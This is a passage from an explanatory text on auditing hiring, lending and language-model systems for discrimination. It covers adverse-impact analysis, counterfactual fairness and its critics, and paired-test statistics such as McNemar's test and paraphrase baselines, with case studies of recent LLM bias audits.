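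Grouping the positions by type of work still hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which narrowly meets the four-fifths rule, but 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact after correction.

The pooled rates agree with the analysis the vendor published in 2023, so the dispute is over which comparison to make. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the EEOC's guidance exists to identify discrimination by a single employer, so merging 156 of them makes little sense. That seems right, since people apply to particular jobs and the pooled rates combine 1,746 of them. Their paper includes no reply from pymetrics. The company could ask for confidential information to be removed before publication, but it could not veto the findings.

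The result is more surprising because pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model, and its games did not openly ask about race. In an earlier study funded by pymetrics, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that training had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. One possible explanation is that real applicants differed from the people on whom the company checked its models, but the records cannot confirm this.

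About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers expect they undercounted the affected applications and positions, because positions with too few applicants of known race were dropped from the analysis. The totals are probably too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who withheld their race fared differently from those who gave it.

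The researchers also used these records to follow individuals across employers. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than if each decision had been independent. This was partly because pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days and some employers shared a model. In a simulation that ran 939 applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But when the researchers limited applicants to a more realistic range of jobs, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

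They contrast this with the 83,000-application experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which total rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the experiment's invented résumés were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants vary, so separate human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak ones.

### Causes and qualifications

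A gap in outcomes does not show what caused it. In the two-job example, the system might have marked down group Y's names in job 2, it might have required a driving licence that fewer Y applicants held, or the Y applicants might have had less experience. All three would produce the same table, but they need different remedies, and a court might reach different conclusions about them.

Bommasani and colleagues faced the same limit. They had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, or of how well the models predicted success at work. They also could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well, which can matter in an American disparate-impact case. Their figures could justify an investigation but do not establish that any employer broke the law.

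Equal selection rates are also inconclusive. Suppose 60% of Y applicants and 40% of X applicants are qualified, and the system selects 40% of each group. The impact ratio is 1.0, but the system has rejected at least a third of the qualified Y applicants, while it could have selected every qualified X applicant.

Auditors often respond by comparing people with similar qualifications, such as the same degree and years of experience. This helps if the records contain everything relevant to the job, which they seldom do. It can also hide the bias the auditor is looking for. Suppose a system gives extra credit for colleges that few Black applicants attended, even though the college has no bearing on the work. Comparing only graduates of the same college will make the system look even-handed.

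## Choosing what a counterfactual test holds fixed

Auditors can seldom find two applicants in the records who differ only in race. In a counterfactual test, they instead edit one applicant's file, but first they have to decide what to change. Suppose a lender's model scores a Black applicant, and the auditor wants to know how it would have scored the same man if he were White. The auditor could change only "Black" to "White" in the file. But if the man had been White, he might have grown up in a different neighbourhood, gone to a different school and built a different credit history, so perhaps those details should change too.

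The choice of what to hold fixed can matter in court. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a man fired for being gay. The majority called this sex discrimination because his employer would not have fired a woman attracted to men (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*). The dissenters replied that the employer would have fired a gay woman too. Both sides imagined changing the employee's sex, but the majority held fixed his attraction to men, while the dissenters held fixed his being gay.

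### Direct and downstream effects

A causal graph is a diagram of what influences what, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, discuss a well-known example from graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap came from pooling departments. Women had applied more to the competitive ones. The graph has two routes from sex to admission:

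sex → admission

sex → department → admission

The single arrow represents the direct effect of sex, and the route through department represents an indirect, or downstream, effect. To isolate the direct effect, a researcher could imagine everyone applying to the maths department and change only the sex on each form.

A label-only test of an AI system measures a direct effect in the same way. The auditor changes the attribute where the input states or signals it and holds everything else fixed. In a downstream test, the auditor also changes whatever the attribute has influenced.

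### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the downstream question a formal definition. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership influences changed to match. In symbols, a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

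for every outcome y and every value a′ that the attribute could take. Here A is the protected attribute, X is the person's other recorded features, and U is the background factors that the attribute does not influence. Ŷₐ(U) is the prediction for someone with that background when the attribute is set to a. Both sides of the equation describe the same person, with the same actual records.

The calculation has three steps:

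1. Infer the person's background factors from their records.
2. Change the attribute.
3. Recompute every feature that the attribute influences, and then the decision.

These steps require a causal model, which is a graph plus an equation for how each feature depends on the others.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race do too, although they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge that group, even if it never records race. In a simple linear version, adding race to the model solves the problem, because the model can then separate the part of the preference for red that reflects aggressive driving from the part that reflects race.

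People easily confuse this definition with a label-only test. The 2025 survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* illustrates the definition with a loan decision that should stay the same if the applicant's race were different, "provided all other attributes remain constant". Under the 2017 definition, only features that race does not influence remain constant.

### One loan, two answers

Suppose a lender approves anyone with a credit score of at least 680, and a White applicant has 690. If an auditor changes the recorded race to Black and leaves the score alone, the lender still approves the loan.

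Now suppose the auditor has a causal model in which race affects neighbourhood and neighbourhood affects credit scores, so that being White adds 30 points. The applicant's background factors account for the other 660. Changing his race to Black lowers his score to 660, and the lender refuses the loan. The lender's rule passes the label-only test but is not counterfactually fair. Under the same model, a Black applicant whom the lender refused at 660 would have scored 690 and received the loan if he had been White.

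The downstream answer depends heavily on the 30-point estimate. If the true effect were 5 points, the counterfactual score would be 685 and the approval would stand. Any effect above 10 points would reverse it.

The lender could make its rule counterfactually fair by subtracting 30 points from White applicants' scores and then approving everyone with at least 660. White applicants would therefore need an unadjusted score of 690. The lender would refuse a White applicant with 680 and approve a Black applicant with an otherwise identical file. A label-only test would flag this, and a court might call it disparate treatment. In this example, a lender that favours higher scores cannot pass both the label-only test and the counterfactual fairness test.

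### Uses and assumptions

A label-only test is good for detecting direct use of an attribute. It needs few causal assumptions, because the auditor can directly compare the two files and the two decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five language models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. This is evidence against a large direct effect of those names in those models, but it doesn't show whether the same models mark people down for their postcodes or for gaps in employment.

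An auditor can test such features one at a time. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes an audit that added a single phrase to a patient's description, such as one about race, insurance or housing, and kept the clinical facts the same. This shows whether a model responds to poor housing, even if the auditor doesn't know how race affects housing. To work out how much of that response falls on one racial group, the auditor would still need to know how housing differs between groups.

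A downstream test is better for judging whether a system passes on disadvantages that arose elsewhere, and for designing one that does not. Its weakness is that it relies on a causal model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable could not confirm the model's equations, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. They tried their method on records of 21,790 American law students, assuming that grades and exam scores depended on race, sex and a hidden quality, "knowledge". Predicting first-year grades from estimated knowledge alone gave an error about 6% larger than using all the features, including race and sex. Those predictions are fair only if the assumptions about knowledge are right.

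Auditors can partly check for counterfactual fairness using recorded outcomes, without a detailed causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, showed that a counterfactually fair algorithm selects every group at the same rate. Unequal selection rates therefore rule out counterfactual fairness, provided that background factors have the same distribution in every group, as such causal models usually assume. The researchers also call counterfactual fairness and demographic parity (equal selection rates) basically equivalent, because a trivial change can make any algorithm with equal selection rates counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that conclusion. The distinction matters to auditors because a system could treat half the people in a group worse on account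 of their race and the other half better, leaving the group's selection rate unchanged.

Measuring what researchers call path-specific effects is a compromise between the two tests. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes how the analyst traces the effect of race along each route in the graph and allows only the routes judged fair. For example, a lender might accept differences that arise through income but not those that arise through neighbourhood. The graph doesn't show which routes are fair, so someone still has to decide.

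### The objection that no edit isolates race

These methods all treat race as one thing and neighbourhood or schooling as another. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this is a mistake, and she and Hu extend the argument to sex in their 2020 paper. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A counterfactual test is supposed to detect discrimination by finding out whether race caused worse treatment.
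2. To isolate the effect of race, the tester must be able to change race without changing the other features in the model, and to change them without changing race. This property is called modularity.
3. Race is a social status, partly made up of those other features, such as where members of a group tend to live, how society has schooled them and what people assume about them.
4. Race and those features are therefore not modular, and no edit can isolate the effect of race.

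The third premise is the most contested. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend it with an analogy to religion. Attending Mass and believing in the Pope's authority are part of what Catholicism is, rather than effects of being Catholic, so it makes little sense to look for the effect of Catholicism with all of them held fixed. They argue that men's greater tendency to apply for maths is likewise part of the social meaning of sex, and that a graph should not show it as a separate effect.

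They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be irrational and unkind, but not wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because earlobes don't affect anyone's place in society. They argue that if sex were only a bodily trait, rejecting women would be no different. The example explains well why sex discrimination is especially harmful, but it supports the third premise less well. Someone could hold that sex is a bodily trait and still think discriminating by it is worse because of how society has treated women. Mossé and colleagues describe a similarly narrow view of race, limited to appearance and ancestry. That view avoids the objection, though they think it does not easily explain cases such as people who pass as members of another race.

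The objection also has a practical side that does not depend on what race is. Kohler-Hausmann points out that an employer may read the same high-school diploma differently on a Black applicant's résumé, knowing that segregation left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine telling prosecutors that two suspects, one Black and one White, were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. A prosecutor might expect that location for the Black suspect but find it surprising for the White one, so matching the files on location makes them differ in how surprising they are. A language model trained on human writing could learn the same expectations.

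Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audits with matched résumés can provide evidence of discrimination, because most people believe that applicants with matching credentials deserve the same response. She argues that the evidence depends on this moral belief and that the experiment has not isolated race.

### Replies to the objection

Kusner and colleagues think it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for a collection of smaller changes, each of which might be possible alone. Other defenders of the test, the statisticians Greiner and Rubin, proposed studying the decision-maker's perception of the applicant's race instead of the race itself, because researchers can vary only the perception.

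Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that perceiving someone's race brings with it beliefs about schooling, income and crime, so the test still does not isolate race. They are right about how to interpret the result, but the test remains well defined because an auditor of software knows exactly which words changed and can see whether the decision changed too.

The chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* recommends reading most audits as tests of "blindness", meaning whether a decision-maker uses an attribute directly. It adds that holding many features constant arguably gives a lower bound on discrimination, since some discrimination may operate through those features. This would not hold if the effects through those features favoured the group that the direct effect harmed. Even a test of blindness requires a view about which features count as part of the attribute. In the car-bargaining study,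 the researchers matched their testers' clothes and scripts but not their accents. The chapter defends this choice, arguing that accent is part of how people understand race.

Mossé and colleagues accept that race may consist partly of other features, and compare it to colour. Turning a red object blue always means replacing some shade of red with some shade of blue, yet redness can still cause a trained bird to peck. Changing a name could be one way of changing race, as swapping crimson for cyan is one way of changing colour. This works only if different ways of making the change have roughly the same effect.

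That condition looks doubtful for language models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts. Different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways, and the choice of cue affected both the size and direction of the apparent bias.

Another approach uses real people and their real work, and changes only the decision procedure. A journal can hide authors' names from reviewers for a random half of its papers, then compare how often it accepts women's papers with and without names. Where nobody has run such an experiment, researchers can look for a natural experiment, in which the procedure changed for other reasons. If the share of papers by women rose at journals that started hiding names but not at journals that didn't, that would suggest that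 hiding names helped. The comparison can mislead if, for example, the switch came with new editors who also encouraged women to submit.

An employer could test a résumé screener in the same way, by hiding names on a random half of real applications. Comparing the two halves would show how hiding names changes each group's selection rate, whatever the names signalled. The employer would need to know applicants' groups, and proxies for group elsewhere in the applications would still affect selection.

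### A rule for choosing the question

Before editing anything, the auditor should write down the claim that the audit has to test and which features would justify a different decision.

To test a claim that a system ignores race, the auditor should change only the label or signal and report exactly what changed. To test a claim that a system does not pass on earlier disadvantages, the auditor should hold fixed the features that justify different treatment and recompute the others that race influences. This second test requires a causal model that the auditor is prepared to defend, and the auditor should report results for a range of plausible effects. In the loan example, the report should state that the loan would still be approved with any neighbourhood effect of up to 10 points. When nobody can defend a causal model, it is safer to compare recorded outcomes or hide the attribute on real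 applications than to invent a model.

If people disagree about whether a feature such as neighbourhood justifies different treatment, the auditor can run the test once with that feature held fixed and once with it allowed to vary, and report both results.

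## Running a paired test and separating bias from noise

To test whether a résumé screener responds to an applicant's sex, an auditor collects several hundred résumés and copies each one, changing only the signal of sex. The auditor sends both versions to the model in separate sessions, repeats every request, and compares the decisions for each pair. Interpreting the results is harder than editing the résumés, because a language model can also change its decision when someone rewords a sentence or repeats the request.

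### Choosing the cases

The best test cases are real ones from the system's own work, with identifying details removed. Some should be borderline. A model will probably recommend an outstanding applicant and reject a hopeless one under any name, so testing only clear-cut cases will reveal little bias even in a biased model. Testing only borderline cases will exaggerate the bias that a typical applicant faces, so the auditor should report the proportion of borderline cases.

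A paired test cannot reveal bias when the model copies its answer from the case description. In a pilot for the November 2026 audit *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, each description included the patient's own pain rating. When asked to assess the pain, the four models tested copied that rating in 61% to 100% of responses, so the researchers replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing or guarding a leg.

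The auditor should also leave out cases where the attribute legitimately matters. For example, a test that swaps patients' sex should not include ovarian cancer cases.

### Choosing the signal

An auditor can state a person's group or imply it, and every signal carries something besides the group:

| Signal | Example | Strength | Confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | "a 38-year-old Black woman" | Changes only a word or two, and models usually register it | May trigger caution that models learned in training; rare in many real documents |
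| Name | Todd Walsh, Jamal Washington | Appears in most real applications | Also suggests class, age and region; models often do not infer race from it |
| Pronoun | "he", "she" | Natural in references and medical notes | Covers only sex or gender, and needs changes throughout the text |
| Affiliation | Treasurer of a women's chess club | Appears in real résumés | Also suggests interests, politics or leadership |
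| Earlier conversation | A user's previous questions | Close to how people use chatbots | Changes the topic, length and style of the prompt |

An affiliation needs a matching replacement. If the auditor deletes "treasurer of a women's chess club", the second version loses an achievement as well as a signal of sex. Changing it to "treasurer of a men's chess club" avoids this.

The way an audit signals a user's race can reverse its result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 for medical, salary and legal advice, and signalled the user's race by label, name, dialect or earlier conversation. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race received more favourable advice. An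 auditor using only one signal would, 32% of the time, have reached a different conclusion about the direction of racial bias from the one that the majority of signals supported.

This is partly because models often miss the subtler signals. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from labels, 9% to 36% of the time from names, depending on the list, and less than 2% of the time from earlier conversations. But a model can respond to a signal without identifying the user's race from it. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other models' did. The researchers recommend using several realistic signals and reporting the results for each separately, because an average could hide opposite results.

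Even two names for the same group can give different results. In the pain audit, Google's Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate other patients' pain slightly higher than White men's, but the gap came almost entirely from one of the two names used for White men. Other patients' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's on a ten-point scale, while the difference from Todd Walsh's was only 0.01. Although the researchers did not formally test the difference between the names, an audit that used only Greg Baker could easily have reported a bias against White men.

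### Editing nothing else

Once the signal is in place, everything else should stay the same. A leftover "he" in a woman's reference makes the document inconsistent, and the model may respond to that inconsistency. Email addresses, titles and file names can also reveal the original identity. A file comparison will list every difference between the two versions, and the auditor should read that list before sending either version to the model.

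How the auditor asks the model to judge applications matters as much as what the applications contain. Vohra and Ravikiran found that when models compared candidates side by side, they favoured the first one, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect in the study. The models also declared a tie whenever two applications were identical except for one detail, whether that detail was race or a hobby. Sending one application per session avoids both problems. If the real system ranks candidates together, the auditor should run every comparison in both orders and give the candidates different but equally strong applications.

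### Repeating the question

An auditor who runs each version of a prompt only once cannot tell whether a particular decision changed because of the name or by chance. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this random variation by giving six models the same 16 invented patients six or ten times, with nothing changed. The study recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Its main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different answers in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The figure for the other five models ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and was not predicted by model size, developer or hosting.

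Instability also depended on the decision. The main model's answers to the same question differed 2.2% of the time about intensive care, but 17.9% of the time about whether to advise caution with a controlled drug. The researchers had given it no criteria for when to advise caution, so some of the inconsistency may come from a vague question. An auditor should define the decision precisely before treating changes in the answers as random.

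Setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero reduces noise but doesn't always eliminate it. At zero, three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer gave the same answer whenever a prompt was repeated, but a hosted model, gpt-oss-20b, still changed its answer in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the main model's instability. But if customers get one answer at the ordinary temperature, either method tests a different system from the one they use.

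Some software also lets the auditor fix the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices, so that both versions of a case use the same random draws. In the pain audit, sharing a seed typically reduced the number of changed answers by about 11%. It made no difference for half of the configurations that accepted a seed, including all those with reasoning switched on or set to high effort.

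### Comparing the pairs

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 résumés in two versions, A with a man's name and B with a woman's, and gets these decisions:

| | B: interview | B: reject |
|---|---|---|
| A: interview | 470 | 60 |
| A: reject | 30 | 440 |

The model recommends interviews for 530 applicants under version A and 500 under version B, a gap of 3 percentage points. The decision is the same in 910 pairs. The other 90 are discordant pairs, of which 60 favour A and 30 favour B. If the name made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour A or B.

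McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from even. If b pairs favour A and c pairs favour B, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

A statistic above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. Here p is about 0.002, which is strong evidence that the model favours the version with the man's name.

Ignoring the pairing would hide this result. The two-proportion z-test assumes the 530 and the 500 come from unrelated groups of applicants, and gives a z of about 1.3 (p ≈ 0.18). Most of the variation in that test comes from differences between strong and weak résumés, which cancel out when each résumé is compared with itself.

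When few pairs are discordant, the auditor should use the exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. Even a split of 8 to 2 has an exact p-value of 0.11. As with recorded outcomes, opposite biases in different jobs can cancel out, so the auditor should test each job separately.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but repeated runs of the same case are not. Running 50 résumés 20 times each produces 1,000 pairs but only 50 separate cases. The auditor should average the results for each case and then compare the averages. The pain audit did this, but with only six cases, its lowest possible p-value was 2/64, or 0.031, even if every case differed in the same direction.

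### Flip rates and direction

Many audits report only the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changes, which is 9% in the example. Suppose the auditor also paraphrases each résumé without changing the name, and this flips 90 decisions too, 45 in each direction. The flip rates are identical, so comparing them shows no effect of the name. But the woman's name hurt 60 applicants and helped 30, and comparing that split with the paraphrases' even split gives a p-value of about 0.02. If the paraphrases had also hurt 60 applicants and helped 30, the auditor would have little reason to blame the name.

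Bellibatlu and colleagues show algebraically why flip rates are so insensitive. Suppose a model approves a case with probability p₁ in one version and p₂ in the other. Two runs of the same version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is that version's instability. The expected flip rate between the versions is

p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = average instability of the two versions + (p₁ − p₂)²

If the model recommends an interview 60% of the time under the man's name and 50% under the woman's, the two versions have instabilities of 48% and 50%, an average of 49%. The expected flip rate between them is 50%, so a bias of ten percentage points adds only one point to the flip rate. An auditor who compared the flip rate with the instability of the woman's version alone would see no increase.

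### The paraphrase baseline

Repeating identical prompts measures a model's randomness but not its sensitivity to wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that this sensitivity undermines many published audits. Changing a patient's sex in a prompt requires changing some words, and the new words differ from the old ones in more than meaning. They might be rarer, for example, or fit the rest of the sentence differently. In causal inference, such an edit is called a compound treatment. It combines the change the auditor wants to study with incidental changes in the text, and either could be responsible if the answer changes.

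Drug trials have the same problem. Taking any pill can affect how patients feel, so researchers give some of them a placebo. Yang and colleagues use a paraphrase as the placebo. They reword the prompt without changing its meaning, then test whether swapping the attribute changes the model's output more than the rewording does.

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the swap. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. A paraphrase that changes much more text than the swap would make almost any swap look harmless, and one that changes much less could make a harmless swap look biased. The researchers had GPT-5.2 rewrite each text, up to 50 times, until the share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the target.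 In one message about arm pain, swapping the patient's sex changed a single token, so the matching paraphrase changed only "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense".

The first test of the method used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. Swapping the gender flipped 14.9% of the answers of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Paraphrasing flipped 14.1%, and the difference was well within chance (p = 0.27). Without this baseline, the gender-swap result would have looked like serious gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter version was steadier, with flip rates of 7.4% for gender swaps and 6.0% for paraphrases. This difference was significant (p = 0.038), so the method found some sensitivity to gender, though far less than the raw flip rate suggests.

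The researchers then reanalysed MedPerturb, a 2025 study that concluded that patients' gender and writing style influenced models' treatment advice. They used its 100 patient descriptions, three questions about care, and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added colourful language such as exclamations. Applying five statistical measures to each combination of edit, question and model gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after a Bonferroni correction, all for colourful language in the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question.

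When checked only against repeated runs, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model appeared to show a real effect, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Some of this drop may be because the two checks used different statistics.

The paraphrase baseline was weaker for the style edits, which rewrote so much text that GPT-5.2 often could not produce paraphrases that changed as much. Every mismatched paraphrase changed less text than the edit did. This made an effect easier to find, so it cannot explain the null results, but it might have inflated the one positive result, for colourful language. For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases were within the target range.

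### Why probabilities reveal more

Yang and colleagues found clear gender bias in how models classify occupations. They asked Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B to identify each person's profession from short biographies of professors and nurses, and swapped the gendered words. For the larger model, the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a matched paraphrase did. An auditor looking at that number might call the model practically unbiased.

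However, the probabilities behind the answers had shifted consistently. The researchers measured the log-odds of "professor", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse". Making a biography female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5 in both models. For a model undecided between the two, this would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. Most answers did not flip, because the models were already nearly certain of them. The shift matters most for borderline people, and a test set with few of them will hide it.

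A flip rate registers a change only when it crosses the line between two answers. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer is still "yes" and the flip rate records nothing. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the whole change. For answer probabilities P before the edit and Q after it, with M as their average,

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if the two versions have no possible answers in common. For the fall from 95% to 85%, it is about 0.02.

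In simulations, Yang and colleagues found that this measure detected moderate effects that flip rates nearly always missed. The difference was greatest when almost all answers were the same. The measure does not capture the direction of an effect, so the researchers recommend regression, as in their log-odds analysis, when the auditor suspects bias against a particular group.

When a company does not let customers see answer probabilities, an auditor can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, though this costs more and is less precise. Asking for a score instead of a decision also preserves more information.

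### Interpreting a null result

A model may still be biased even if a swap's effect does not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The test may have had too few cases to detect the bias, which might be true of the reanalysis of 100 patient descriptions. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, particularly in medicine, where a different word may make a symptom sound worse. This inflates the baseline, so a real bias must be larger to exceed it.

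A paired test can also miss bias if its measure doesn't suit the question. Yang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to reanalyse DiscrimEval, a 2023 set of hypothetical decisions about people. Describing a person as Black instead of White raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.0 on average, and the other three racial contrasts also showed increases. None of the 14 contrasts by race, gender or age exceeded the paraphrase baseline, but these tests compared the size of the changes and ignored their direction. As with the 60–30 split, they could miss a consistent preference among equally large but random changes.

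High sensitivity to paraphrasing is a finding in itself, even if the system treats men and women alike. A patient whose diagnosis depends on whether the doctor writes "somewhat" or "fairly" has a legitimate complaint.

To claim that a difference is negligible, an auditor needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the auditor chooses the largest difference that would not matter, such as one point on a ten-point pain scale. If the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that margin on both sides of zero, the data support the claim at the usual 5% level. An interval that includes zero but extends beyond the margin does not support the claim.

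### The pain-treatment audit

In the United States, patients from racial and ethnic minorities receive less pain treatment than White patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* tests whether language models reproduce this disparity. It describes each patient under eight identities, combining four races (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) with two sexes. It signals identity with an explicit label in one condition and a name in the other, and compares each identity with a White man in the same case.

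The researchers began with four open-weight models and six cases, then expanded to 24 configurations of 17 models. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, some tested with reasoning both on and off. Seventeen configurations also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain, a set written by a clinician. They collected 58,080 responses between 5 and 7 November 2026.

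None of the 1,386 comparisons in the expanded study was significant after correction for the false discovery rate. For pain ratings, equivalence tests support the stronger conclusion that every difference was equivalent to zero within one point on the ten-point scale. In the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point.

When the researchers corrected for multiple tests within each configuration separately, six differences remained. All six favoured Black patients over White men, and all appeared with explicit labels. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. The corresponding pain ratings were at most 0.17 points higher. With names instead of labels, no differences remained even under this more lenient correction. The researchers suggest that training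 may have taught models to take particular care when a prompt states someone's race, but they did not test this.

The evidence about opioids is weaker. The six-case study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended strong opioids. In the Q-Pain cases, 229 of 238 differences in opioid offers were equivalent to zero within 10 points, but only 170 were within 5 points. Nine of the 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so other groups could hardly be offered one more often. The reference answer was a low dose in all 50 cases, so the audit could not test whether models wrongly give opioids to some groups when they should refuse.

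Differences between models were much larger. The share of responses giving the White man a high dose ranged from 6% for Gemma 3 12B to 93% for Llama 3.2 3B. The same Gemma model recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often through a hosted service than in a compressed copy on a local computer. The hosted and local versions also ran on different software, so the compression may not be the cause. Either way, an audit result for one installation may not apply to another of the same model.

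The researchers did not preregister their hypotheses, and they asked for short answers in a fixed format, which might suppress a bias that longer reasoning would show. Still, within this task, the audit is good evidence against a large racial or sex bias in pain ratings. It took precautions that many earlier audits lacked, including several names per group, analysis by case, a measure of the model's own instability and a stated margin for equivalence.

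### Tone and quality of advice

A model can answer everyone and still give some people worse answers. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues asked a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice in 30 situations. They repeated each situation with eight user identities, which varied by age, sex and whether the user was an immigrant. Neither model refused anyone. The researchers used word lists to measure politeness, negative language and hedging (words such as "might" and "perhaps"), and software to score how positive each reply sounded.

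GPT-4 hedged more with younger US-born men than with older US-born women, at 0.73 hedging words per 100 compared with 0.40 (p = 0.012). Llama's replies to older immigrant women sounded less positive than its replies to younger immigrant men (p = 0.047). These results are weak evidence of bias. The researchers compared all 28 pairs of identities on four measures in two models, which makes 224 tests, and reported the largest gaps without correcting for the number of tests. Chance alone would typically produce about 11 p-values below 0.05. The researchers also collected only one reply per prompt and had no paraphrase baseline. The difference in hedging is at most about half a word per reply.

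The design is still useful because many systems give advice instead of decisions. It would be stronger if auditors chose one or two measures in advance, collected several replies to each prompt, and had people who cannot see the user's identity judge whether the advice differs in substance.

### Swapping politicians, countries and companies

Auditors can use the same method for attributes that discrimination law does not cover. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) inserted the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries into thousands of invented sentences, each written so that it determined the right answer. For example, if a funding claim collapsed when partners tried to verify it, the model should label the claimant "not credible", whether the name is Sweden or Algeria. The audit covered 16 open-weight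 models, three languages and four prompt styles, and produced 1.9 billion data points.

For each name and sentence, the researchers turned the model's answer probabilities into a score s, with higher values for more favourable labels. They then compared it with the scores of all the other names in the same sentence:

bias score = (s − mean of all names) / standard deviation of all names

Averaging over about 1,000 sentences per task reduces the influence of any one wording. To check that invented sentences were a fair substitute for real ones, the researchers also put the names into news articles, tweets and other real text. For Llama 3 70B, the correlations between scores on the invented and real text ranged from 0.74 to 0.98.

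Models tended to favour centrist and left-wing politicians over right-wing ones, women over men, and Western countries over those of the Global South. Scores for politicians ranged from −0.87 for Donald Trump to +0.55 for Jacinda Ardern, and scores for countries from −1.26 for North Korea to +0.62 for Sweden. The patterns were weaker when prompts were in Russian or Chinese rather than English, but they did not reverse. They also depended on the task. Israel scored above average on three tasks but well below average when the question was whether a country had broken international law.

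The scores are relative. The formula divides by the spread among names, so a small difference in probability can produce a large score if the model treats nearly all names alike. A score of −0.87 therefore does not show how often a model gave Trump the wrong label.

Elbouanani and colleagues also caution that the scores may reflect knowledge of the world as well as unfairness. A model that links North Korea with breaches of international law has learned that link from real reports, but it should not let the link override a sentence that clearly describes compliance. Politicians' names are also hard to interpret because each identifies one person with a particular history. The gap between left-wing and right-wing politicians is an average over many such people, and it could come from their ideology, their scandals or the tone of their press coverage.

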